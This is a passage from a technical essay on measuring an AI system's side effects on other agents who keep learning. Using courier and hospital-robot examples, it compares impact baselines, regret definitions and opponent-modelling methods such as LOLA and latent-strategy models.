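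Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, switched human learning off and on within one simulation. They gave 1,200 simulated drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, 1,000 days to learn their routes, and then replaced 377 of them with AI vehicles. The remaining humans stopped learning for 3,000 days while the fleet trained, and then resumed for another 2,000. A fleet rewarded for delaying humans had lengthened human journeys by 5.43% by the end, and it delayed them more after they resumed learning than while they were not learning. The fleet was also still learning in that last phase, so the humans' response may not account for the whole increase. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

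Akman and colleagues' drivers learn more slowly than the courier, moving their estimates a fifth of the way toward each new result. At that rate, the courier would leave the main road on day 5 and lose 230, so the halfway rule has little effect on the total.

### The starting state and the new courier

The starting-state baseline treats any learning by others as a deviation, whether or not the AI caused it. A courier new to the town might guess that the clear main road pays 16. Even with no fleet, its estimate would rise to 18 after one trip, 19 after two and 19.5 after three. The baseline would attribute these deviations of 2, 3 and 3.5 from the starting estimate entirely to the AI. If the measure is based on reachability, the first trip also makes the starting state permanently unreachable, as the customer's meal did in the sushi room, because the courier cannot go back to never having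 driven the road.

Before-and-after comparisons also use the starting state as the baseline, and they can work if the learners have settled first. Jamróz and colleagues simulated a town of human drivers for 200 days before introducing the fleet, and compared journey times on days 301 to 400 with those on days 101 to 200. Drivers with settled habits would presumably have kept them if the fleet had never arrived, so the earlier period is a fair stand-in for the later one without the fleet. This depends on nothing else changing in the meantime, which researchers can ensure in a simulation but not in a real town.

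### Full inaction and the courier nobody can observe

The inaction baseline uses the right comparison, since the courier would have earned 600 if the fleet had never come. But the 600 is hard to find because it requires simulating a courier that never met the fleet, and the real courier met it on day 1.

Suppose that roadworks on days 10 and 11 would have cut the main road's pay to 8 even without the fleet. The courier would then have gone through the same two bad days, a little later, and left for the back road on day 12. Its earnings without the fleet would have been

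$$9 \times 20 + 2 \times 8 + 19 \times 13 = 443,$$

and the fleet's true cost would be $443 - 380 = 63$. A designer whose simulation leaves out the roadworks still gets 220. The error is 157 at the end of the month and grows by 7 a day after that, because the simulated courier is enjoying a road that the real one would have abandoned.

A small error in simulating a learner can affect everything the learner does next in the simulation, whereas a small error in simulating a falling vase ends when the vase lands. Watching the real courier does not correct the error, because the real courier is on the back road in both cases.

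*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* represents the world without the AI by a separate transition matrix, $P_\varnothing$, and treats it as uncertain, because the designer may not know how the world would develop or may not have had time to specify it. One fixed matrix can describe a learner if the state includes what the learner has learned. For the courier, that means adding its two estimates to the description of the traffic. The state "main-road estimate 14, fleet absent" then leads to "main-road estimate 17" by a rule that never changes. This solves the formal problem of non-stationarity, but someone still has to find out the estimates and the rule.

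### Stepwise inaction and the moving baseline

The stepwise baseline restarts from the actual state each day, so it includes every adaptation that has already happened. By day 3, the baseline courier already avoids the main road. The fleet can then fill that road every day with no measured impact, because the comparison is no longer with a world in which the courier still uses it.

Rollouts in which the courier learns capture this lasting harm only if they are long enough. If each one covers the current day and the following week, day 2 shows a loss of $12 + 7 \times 7 = 61$, and the month's total is 73 instead of 220.

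The fleet must also be idle for the rest of each rollout. Lindner and colleagues object to idle rollouts because, for example, an AI that has just jumped gets no chance to land. They suggest letting the AI follow its current policy instead. For the courier, this would give a loss of 7 on day 1, 7 on day 2 and nothing afterwards. If the fleet is coming back tomorrow, a day off today only postpones the courier's switch by a day, which is worth $20 - 13 = 7$. That is the right value for a single day off, but the total of 14 is far from the effect of the whole month, because one day's future is no longer the next day's baseline, so the terms do not cancel.

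Gains and losses must also keep their signs. Suppose the fleet leaves after day 20, and on day 21 its operator pays the courier's fuel for one trip on the main road. The courier finds the road clear and earns 7 a day more for the last ten days, a gain of 70. The true loss for the month is then $220 - 70 = 150$. Relative reachability, one of the deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested, counts only losses, and doing the same with the courier's earnings would give 220. Attainable utility counts every change as a deviation, which would give 290 here.

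Even when all these conditions hold, the stepwise method takes at least as much simulation as full inaction. It needs a new simulation of the courier without the fleet every day, while full inaction needs only one. But it gives the designer a separate figure for each action, which is useful for training.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still uses the simplest form of the comparison in its proposal for insuring the actions of AI agents. An action counts as having a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of the outside world, compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change. A contract fixes a safe default for each action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, so the operator cannot pick a flattering comparison afterwards. This works well for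 payments and deleted files. But comparing next states would miss most of the effect when a customer gradually stops reading the emails, which is a case like the courier's.

### Rewarding an AI for other agents' prospects

All of these calculations used the courier's earnings, whereas the usual deviation measures concern what the AI itself can reach or achieve. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed measuring the effect on others directly. They give the AI a reward for the future returns of whoever uses the environment after it. Let $r_1$ be the AI's own reward, and let $P(V)$ be the probability that $V$ is the right value function for the others. When the AI finishes its task in a final state $s'$, its reward is

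$$\alpha_1 r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s'),$$

and before that it is just $\alpha_1 r_1(s, a, s')$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called caring coefficients. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the AI is indifferent to everyone else.

One variant replaces the sum with the lowest value that any possible $V$ gives to $s'$, to guard against the worst case. A second variant keeps the sum but replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The AI then loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. This is a starting-state baseline applied to other agents' prospects. For agents that act at the same time as the AI, Alamdari and colleagues instead add a weighted share of the others' expected rewards at every step.

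They tested the idea in a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. When both act at once, the AI's behaviour depends on how much weight it gives to the other agent:

| Weight on the other agent | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
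| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key reduces the AI's reward by 1 and prevents a loss of 90 for the other agent, so a weight of 1/90 is enough. Going second reduces the AI's reward by 8 and prevents a loss of 8 for the other agent, so it requires a weight above 1.

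In a version where the second agent arrives after the AI has left, giving that agent a high weight led the AI to carry extra materials to the factory for it, though the AI lost at least as much by doing this as the second agent saved. In another gridworld, an AI that put great weight on a garden's owner gave up 50 to build a fence round the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer path. Caring about others in this sense still requires deciding how much each of them counts.

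Alamdari and colleagues say that the other agents "are not learning their behavior". In most of the experiments, they trained those agents first, fixed their policies, and used the resulting value functions to train the AI. In the version where the agents act simultaneously, they wrote the second agent's policy by hand. If the key is missing, this agent walks to where the AI might return it and waits. After a few such waits, an agent that could learn might start racing for the key. The researchers fixed the other agents' policies because this keeps the environment an ordinary Markov decision process from the AI's side.

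The assumption hides the lasting harm to the courier. If the fleet finishes its work on day 30 and leaves the road clear, the value function under the courier's original policy is 600 for the following month, the same as if the fleet had never come. Even the variant that penalises losses therefore measures no loss. But the courier actually stays on the back road and earns 390. The formula for simultaneous action is wrong in a different way. It holds the courier's policy fixed and counts a loss of 360 while the fleet is there.

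The formula doesn't require this. If the state included the courier's estimates, $V$ could assign 390 to a state where the road is clear and the courier's estimate for it is 11. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how to obtain realistic value functions, which is considerably harder when the affected agent learns.

### Has later work dropped the fixed policies?

Later work has mostly not studied affected agents that learn. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returned to the proposal, but the other agents were still "operating under fixed policies". In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the AI doesn't need to know other agents' rewards, because it values their situation using estimates from its own experience. It broke a water vat to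 free a trapped person in at least 99.5% of late training episodes, and left vats alone more often when nobody was inside. However, the trapped person never moves or learns.

*MAGIC* (2026), a method for training teams of agents, comes closer in one respect, since it uses a learned model to predict how an agent's alternative actions would change its teammates' futures. It holds the teammates' actions at the moment of comparison fixed across those alternatives.

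Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, partly drop the assumption. They want an AI to maintain people's power, which they measure by how reliably each person could attain a wide range of possible goals. Their model of human behaviour depends on the state, which includes the effects of the AI's past actions, but not on the AI's policy, which people cannot observe. They specify that the model includes how people adapt to the AI's past behaviour. A courier that avoids a road after two bad days would fit this description.

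Someone has to supply that model of adaptation, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper. Their objective also has no baseline. It ranks states by how much power people have in them, so measuring how much of that power is due to the AI would still require a comparison world.

Researchers outside the side-effects literature routinely model how other agents learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains a language-model agent to steer the learning of another. One test is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare, but a shaper could lead the pair to hunt stag together. The other agent learns with or without the shaper, so comparing the two conditions is an adaptive comparison, like the one that gives 220 for the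 courier. However, the experiment was meant to influence the learner, not to measure side effects.

The assumption that an affected agent's policy is fixed is becoming harder to justify, even over short periods. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied set of other players. The trained models adapted to a new player within a single episode, using the record of play so far. Such a model can therefore change how it treats the AI during a game even if its weights are frozen.

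## How long to keep the AI's behaviour steady before reading the effect

An affected agent that learns may still be reacting to what the AI did last week. If the AI has since changed its behaviour, a measurement this week would mix the effects of both behaviours. Online learning theory, the study of repeated decision-making in conditions that may change, helps determine how long to wait and when no wait would be long enough.

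The theory treats the AI as a *player* and the affected agent as its *opponent*, who reacts to the AI but isn't necessarily hostile. In each of $T$ rounds, the player takes an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss in round $t$, $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, may depend on every action so far, because the opponent may have reacted to any of them. With *bandit feedback*, the player sees only the loss of the action it took. These losses are the AI's, but the same comparisons work for the affected agent's losses.

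### External regret and policy regret

*Regret* is the player's total loss minus the loss of a baseline in which it repeats the best single action. Let $X_1, \dots, X_T$ be the actions the player took and $y$ the repeated action. *External regret* is

$$\max_y \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t) - f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, y)\right].$$

In every round, this keeps the history that really happened and puts in $y$ for that round alone. *Policy regret* is

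$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y).$$

Here the baseline player has repeated $y$ since the first round, and the opponent has reacted to that. If the opponent doesn't react to the player, as with the weather, the two definitions agree. If the opponent does react, external regret has the same flaw as the stepwise baseline without rollouts, because both change one action at a time and leave the past unchanged. Policy regret is closer to the inaction baseline, with $y$ in place of doing nothing.

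Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret describes a situation that could never arise, in which the opponent reacts to the player's original actions while the player manages to "secretly play" something else.

A player can also have low external regret because its own earlier actions raised the losses of the alternatives. Suppose the linen robot normally loses 0.2 a day, whether it barges through the ward or drives gently. But if it barged yesterday, the staff keep the doors shut today and it loses 1 either way. A robot that barges for 100 days loses $0.2 + 99 = 99.2$. Its external regret is zero, because driving gently would have lost just as much on each day. A robot that had driven gently from the start would have lost 20, so the policy regret is 79.2.

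### Reactions that never end

Regret is *sublinear* if its average per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent.

The proof needs only an opponent who reacts to the player's first move in every later round. Let $p$ be the probability that the player opens with a given action $y$. In round 1, every action has a loss of 0. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the player opened with $y$, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $p(T-1)$, while repeating some other action from the start would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, at least one has $p \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the opponent can choose $y$ to make the expected loss at least $(T-1)/2$. External regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

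A single run contains only one opening move, so on its own it can't show how that move affected later rounds. Suppose the AI opens with $y$ and then loses 1 in each of the next 999 rounds. The opponent might be reacting to $y$, or might have imposed those losses anyway. The opening move caused all 999 losses in the first case and none in the second, but the record is the same, and a longer run doesn't help to tell them apart. The analyst needs other agents who faced a different opening move, or some independent reason to think that reactions fade.

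### Waiting out a short memory

An opponent has memory $m$ if the loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it. A variation on the courier example shows that waiting works with such an opponent. The payoffs are still 20 on a clear main road, 8 on a congested one and 13 on the back road. But this time the courier follows the traffic reports and takes the back road if the fleet used the main road on either of the previous two days. The fleet alternates between equal blocks of days on and off the main road.

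| Days per block | Average earnings, fleet on | Average earnings, fleet off | Apparent daily loss | Daily loss after dropping two days per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | No days left |
| 2 | 10.5 | 13 | 2.5 | No days left |
| 3 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 12.3 | 18 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 30 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 7 |

The fleet looks harmless when it alternates daily, because the courier never gets back to the main road. The settled effect is 7 a day, the difference between 20 and 13. Any block longer than two days gives exactly that figure if the analyst drops the first two days, because by then the courier remembers only the behaviour under test.

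An AI that has to find its best action while it runs can use the same idea. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm, repeat each action it chooses for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, and feed back the average loss as if the batch had been one round. If the algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and $\tau > m$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

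The term $Tm/\tau$ covers the start of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. Longer batches reduce this term, but they leave the algorithm with fewer results to learn from, which raises $\tau R(T/\tau)$. The final $\tau$ covers an unfinished last batch.

EXP3 is a standard algorithm that picks actions at random, favouring those with low losses so far. With two actions, its $R(J)$ is about $3.1\sqrt{J}$. For a million rounds and a memory of 10, the bound is as follows.

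| Rounds per batch | Fewer results to learn from | Reactions to the previous action | Bound on policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 10,300 | 909,100 | 919,400 |
| 47 | 21,400 | 212,800 | 234,200 |
| 345 | 57,900 | 29,000 | 87,200 |
| 5,000 | 220,300 | 2,000 | 227,300 |

The paper's formula, which doesn't use the length of the memory, gives a batch of 47. The best choice, about 345, is far longer than the memory and lowers the bound to 0.09 a round. To get below 0.1 a round, the run has to be roughly 65,000 times as long as the memory, which is over 1,200 years for a porter who remembers one week. The run has to be this long because the guarantee covers losses that change in the worst possible way. Measuring an agent whose reactions follow a steady rule takes much less time, and three-day blocks were enough for the courier.

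With the best batch length, this bound grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, and Arora and colleagues left open whether a better method existed. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no method can beat $T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors under bandit feedback, where the player sees only the loss of the action it chose. The proof uses one of the simplest opponents with a memory, which adds 1 to the player's loss each time the player changes action. If the player could see the loss of every action, regret would grow only as $\sqrt{T}$.

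*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition that the player can find out which action is better only by switching between them. Suppose one action is better by 0.01 a round over a million rounds. Leaving constants aside, finding out which one takes about 10,000 switches, and at a loss of 1 per switch, that comes to 10,000. The player would lose the same amount by never finding out, at 0.01 a round.

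*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives a method that improves on plain batches by a logarithmic factor, and proves that no method does better, apart from constants. The method switches at random moments within each block, at most four times, and gives most weight to observations near a switch, which is the opposite of dropping the first days after a switch. This works in Gan's problem because a switch adds a fixed penalty and doesn't affect later losses, whereas the courier's earnings are misleading just after a switch.

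### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where a player can't do well on both policy regret and external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. In the smallest version, the payoff depends on the current action and the two before it. Suppose the robot either waits for the porter at the lift or pushes in. If it waited the last two times, the payoff is ½ for waiting again and 1 for pushing in. In all other cases the porter is annoyed and the payoff is 0.

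| Behaviour | Payoff per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always wait | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Wait, wait, push in, and repeat | ⅓ | 0 | ⅙ |
| Always push in | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Always waiting is the best fixed action, but its external regret is high because a secret push would have given a payoff of 1 in every round. To keep external regret low, the robot must rarely wait three times in a row. A push then follows nearly every pair of consecutive waits, so the robot can get a payoff of 1 at most once in three rounds. Its payoff per round is therefore at least ⅙ lower than if it had always waited. The published proof makes the stronger claim that the payoff is near zero. The middle row of the table rules this out, but the theorem still holds.

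Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such payoffs may not arise in practice, because real opponents pursue their own interests. They show that the conflict disappears in a two-player game if both sides use *stable* learning algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if altering the last $m$ moves it has seen changes its behaviour only a little. For EXP3, these changes add up to about $m\sqrt{T}$ over the whole run. Policy regret is at most external regret plus a multiple of this total, so it is sublinear too.

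This reply gives only limited reassurance about measurement, because its version of policy regret changes only the last $m$ moves before each round, and $m$ has to be well below $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, a stable learner changes its behaviour by about 1% a round. Five altered moves therefore make a difference of about 5%, but a few hundred could change its behaviour completely. The two kinds of regret agree because a slow learner has had little time to react, which is also why a frozen policy is good enough for a one-off surprise.

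If both players have sublinear policy regret in this sense, their play approaches a set of *policy equilibria*, in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action once the other's reaction is counted. The more familiar *coarse correlated equilibrium* also rules out gains from switching to a fixed action, but assumes that the other player doesn't react. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but not the reverse.

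Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are in a policy equilibrium, because permanent defection would bring permanent retaliation. They are not in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because either player would do better by defecting if the other kept cooperating. An analyst who watched them would see only cooperation, and so could not learn from the record how much a player would lose by defecting.

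### Games with changing or hidden states

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study games with states, in which the opponent reacts to the player's whole policy. Sublinear policy regret is again impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory. If the opponent's rule for reacting can change between episodes, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the opponent has no memory.

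Even an opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule might react to each policy in an unrelated way, so the learner would have to try every policy. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that similar policies draw similar reactions, and then achieve policy regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Without an assumption like this, measuring the effect of one version of an AI gives no information about the effect of the next.

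*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, June 2026) extends this to games where each side gets only partial signals of the state. Policy regret again grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on that rate. Regret grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$ because the opponent's rule for reacting stays the same throughout.

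The algorithm works in epochs and uses one policy in each. It discards the first $m-1$ episodes of an epoch as a warm-up, where $m$ is the length of the opponent's memory in episodes, then collects data for at most 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. If $m$ is 10 and no epoch ends early, ten epochs take 90 warm-up episodes and 2,046 episodes of data, so warm-ups are about 4% of the total.

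After each episode, the algorithm tests the model behind its chosen policy against the data and ends the epoch if that model fits much worse than the best alternative. Arora proves that without this test, a badly chosen policy can stay in use for a fixed share of the run. Keeping a policy longer gives a clearer measurement of its effect but also prolongs any harm it does. The algorithm requires knowledge of the opponent's memory and a set of models that includes the true one, and its planning step is intractable in general.

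Arora also covers memory that fades gradually. In each episode, the opponent's internal state keeps a share $\gamma$ of its old value and takes the rest from the player's current policy. The warm-up then needs about $\log(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes. For $T = 10{,}000$ episodes, that is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 991 if it is 0.99. If it is enough for the state to be within 0.05 of its settled value, the warm-up could stop after about 35 episodes in the first case and 370 in the second.

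### Memory that is long or unknown

We don't know people's $m$ or $\gamma$ in advance, and a person can keep reacting to an event for longer than their memory reaches back. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that an opponent who remembers only one round can still be influenced by older events, because its own last action may depend on them. For example, if a porter blocks the lift whenever the robot pushed in the day before or he blocked it the day before, a single push makes him block it every day afterwards.

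Liu and colleagues assume exponentially decaying memory instead. Given the last $L$ rounds, earlier events can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 5, the probability can change by at most about 1.6%. With the same $\gamma$ and $L = 0$, the limit is a factor of two, so no history could turn a porter who never blocks the lift into one who always does. The assumption makes learning possible because it rules out grudges, but real porters may hold them.

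*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the opponent's total reaction to stay within a limit proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. This requirement may suit a learning algorithm, but it doesn't suit an impact measurement because the size of the reaction is what we are trying to measure.

The wait is longer still when outcomes take time to confirm. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that try to detect money laundering. Launderers watch which transactions get frozen and respond by splitting payments, changing routes and replacing accounts. Investigators typically take weeks to months to confirm that a transaction was illicit. If launderers took three months to settle into a response and confirmation took another three, a bank could not cleanly measure the effect of a new policy for at least six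 months. Freezing also removes accounts and transactions from the network, so returning to the old policy does not restore the old conditions.

A steady reading can be misleading for the original courier, which relies on its own experience of the roads. Suppose the fleet stays off the road for ten days, drives for ten and then stays off for another ten. After the analyst drops the first two days of each block, the courier's daily earnings are 20, 13 and 13. The two blocks without the fleet differ, so either the courier's memory outlasts the block or something else has changed. Returning to an earlier behaviour is an easy and useful check, but it can miss the problem. If the fleet drives in the first block, the readings are 13 every time and the fleet seems to have no effect, however long the blocks are. The analyst would need a courier that had never met the fleet to detect the loss of 7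 a day.

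## Predicting how another agent will learn before the AI is deployed

If no such courier exists, the analyst has to simulate one with a *learner model*, which predicts how an agent will behave next from its experience. The analyst runs the model with the fleet on the main road and again without it, then compares the courier's earnings. Both runs are simulations, so the analyst can do them before the fleet is deployed.

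Researchers in multi-agent learning have built such models, but to help an agent get more reward while the agents around it keep changing. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for handling this change into five groups, from least to most sophisticated: ignoring it, forgetting old data, preparing for known types of opponent, learning a model of the opponent, and modeling how the opponent reasons about the agent.

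The example of the original courier, which learns from its own trips, shows what impact each approach would give. The fleet drives on the main road for 30 days, the courier switches to the back road on day 3, and the true loss is 220.

| Approach | What the analyst assumes about the courier | Reported loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | It keeps its old habits | 360 |
| Forget | Its habits are those of the past week | 72 |
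| Known types | It never leaves the main road, or it follows the traffic reports, with equal probability | 287.5 |
| Learn a model | It has two habits and switched between them on day 3 | 24 or 220 |
| Model its reasoning | It foresees the congestion | 210 |

An analyst who ignores the change in the other agent's behavior makes a frozen-policy comparison. More data doesn't help much. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts how often the opponent has taken each action and treats those shares as a fixed strategy. If the courier used the main road on all 100 days before the fleet came and on only the first 2 of the 30 days after, it has used that road on 102 of 130 days. Fictitious play therefore still gives a 78% chance that the courier will use the main road the next day, even though it stopped doing so four weeks earlier.

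Forgetting old observations corrects the forecast of the courier's road but not the measurement of impact. Suppose that each morning the analyst multiplies the congestion loss of 12 by the share of the past seven days on which the courier used the main road. The reported loss stays at 12 for three days and fades to zero by day 10, for a total of 72. From then on, the analyst predicts the courier's road correctly every day but reports no impact, because the simulated courier without the fleet has the same new habit. Some methods in this group also assume that opponents change slowly, but the courier switches roads overnight even though its estimates change gradually.

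Preparing for known types works if the right type is on the list. A courier that never leaves the main road would lose 360, and one that follows the traffic reports would lose 215, so an analyst who considers them equally likely reports an expected loss of 287.5. On day 2 the real courier takes the main road again, which rules out the type that follows traffic reports. On day 3 it takes the back road, which rules out the only type left on the list. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the same weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent prepared for three strategies will respond poorly to most changes once the opponent adds a fourth.

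Methods that learn a model start without a list. They typically assume that the opponent keeps to one strategy for a while and occasionally switches, and they try to detect each switch and recognise an old strategy when it returns. For the courier, such a method would find two habits and a switch on day 3, which is accurate but leaves out the reason for the switch. If the analyst assumes that the courier would have switched anyway, the courier has lost 12 because of the fleet on each of the first two days, for a total of 24. If the fleet caused the switch, the total loss is 220. To choose between these totals, the analyst needs a model of the courier's learning rule as well as its habits.

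Modelling the opponent's reasoning starts from some basic strategies. The opponent picks its best response to those, the agent picks its best response to that, and so on. A courier that has read the fleet's schedule would work out that the main road will be congested and take the back road from day 1, losing 210. This prediction is nearly right at first, but it assumes the wrong mechanism. When the fleet leaves, a courier that reasons this way returns to the main road the next morning, while the real one stays away because its estimate of that road is low. After another 30 days, the predicted loss is still 210, but the true loss is 430. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also note that someone has to specify the basic strategies in advance and that the best responses can take a lot of computation.

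### Predicting one step of learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put a learning rule for the other agent inside the AI's own update. Their method is known as LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ be the numbers that fix the AI's policy, $\theta^2$ those that fix the other agent's, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A *naive learner* treats the other agent as fixed and changes its own policy in whatever direction raises its return. If the other agent is naive, its next step is

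$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The AI therefore aims for a high return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. For a small step this is roughly

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Foerster and colleagues insert the formula for $\Delta\theta^2$ and differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$, but only through $\Delta\theta^2$ in the second term. With a step size $\delta$ for the AI, this gives the update

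$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 .$$

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ measures how much a change in the AI's policy alters the direction in which the other agent learns, and $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much the AI gains or loses from the resulting change in the other agent's policy.

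Let $x$ be how often the linen robot gives way to the porter and $y$ how often he holds the lift for it. Suppose the robot's return is $2y - x$ and the porter's is $xy - y^2/2$. The porter's gradient is $x - y$, so he gradually comes to hold the lift as often as the robot gives way. A naive robot uses only its direct gradient, which is $-1$, so it gives way less and less. LOLA adds $2 \times 1 \times \eta$ to that gradient. If $\eta$ is 0.25, the sum is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, so the robot still gives way less over time, but the decline is slower. If $\eta$ is above 0.5, it gives way more.

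Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of them learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner would have got −1.99 against another naive learner, so playing against LOLA improved its result by 0.45, although the LOLA learner gained more.

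These results rely on exact knowledge of the other agent's parameters and payoffs. In a harder game, two agents collect coloured coins and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes the method inconsistent against any other kind of learner, and that two LOLA agents each expect to shape the other without adapting in return.

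### Predicting the next encounter

The porter's parameters are not available for inspection, and a robot that meets him once a day may only need to know roughly what he will do next time. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, therefore summarise the other agent's policy as a *latent strategy* $z$, a short list of numbers that the AI never observes directly. The strategy stays the same during an encounter and changes afterwards, depending on what happened:

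$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the AI's record of states, actions and rewards in encounter $i$.

After each encounter, a network called the encoder turns the record into a guess at the other agent's next strategy. A second network, the decoder, uses that guess to predict the states and rewards of the next encounter. Training makes these predictions as accurate as possible, so the encoder learns to capture the parts of the strategy that affect the AI. The AI chooses its actions based on the predicted strategy and learns to earn a high total reward over many encounters.

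Xie and colleagues tried this on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped a shot. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one trained without latent strategies stopped 44%, and one trained with them stopped 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for saves on the left. By choosing where to block, it got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if shots were spread evenly over left, middle and right.

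Xie and colleagues also trained a blocker with the same encoder and decoder, changing only the objective so that it maximised its reward in the current encounter alone. It predicted the striker's aim but didn't steer it, and the striker's shots stayed evenly spread. LOLA's update can be split in the same way. The term $\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ on its own measures the AI's influence on the other agent's next step, and multiplying it by the AI's interest in that step produces a plan for using the influence. A model good enough to measure influence can therefore also be used to exert it, so an auditor who builds an accurate learner model of hospital porters has reason to keep it out of the robot's training.

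The latent-strategy model has two gaps as an impact measure. It learns only what affects the AI's own observations and rewards, so it could miss that a striker is getting tired or losing interest. It also needs the record of an encounter as input, so an analyst can use it to compare a busy robot with an idle one, if the data include idle robots, but not with having no robot at all.

People are harder to predict than robot arms. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the influencing blocker against humans, but it failed when people shot imperfectly because it had learned to stop the puck with the edge of its paddle. The version that only predicts stopped 29 of 40 shots by one expert, while the blocker without latent strategies stopped 18.

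### Predicting where learning ends

In the porter's case, LOLA with $\eta = 0.25$ changes $x$ in the wrong direction because it accounts for only one step of the porter's learning. Given time, the porter will match the robot's courtesy completely, so $y = x$ and the robot's return is $2x - x = x$. The robot therefore does best by always giving way.

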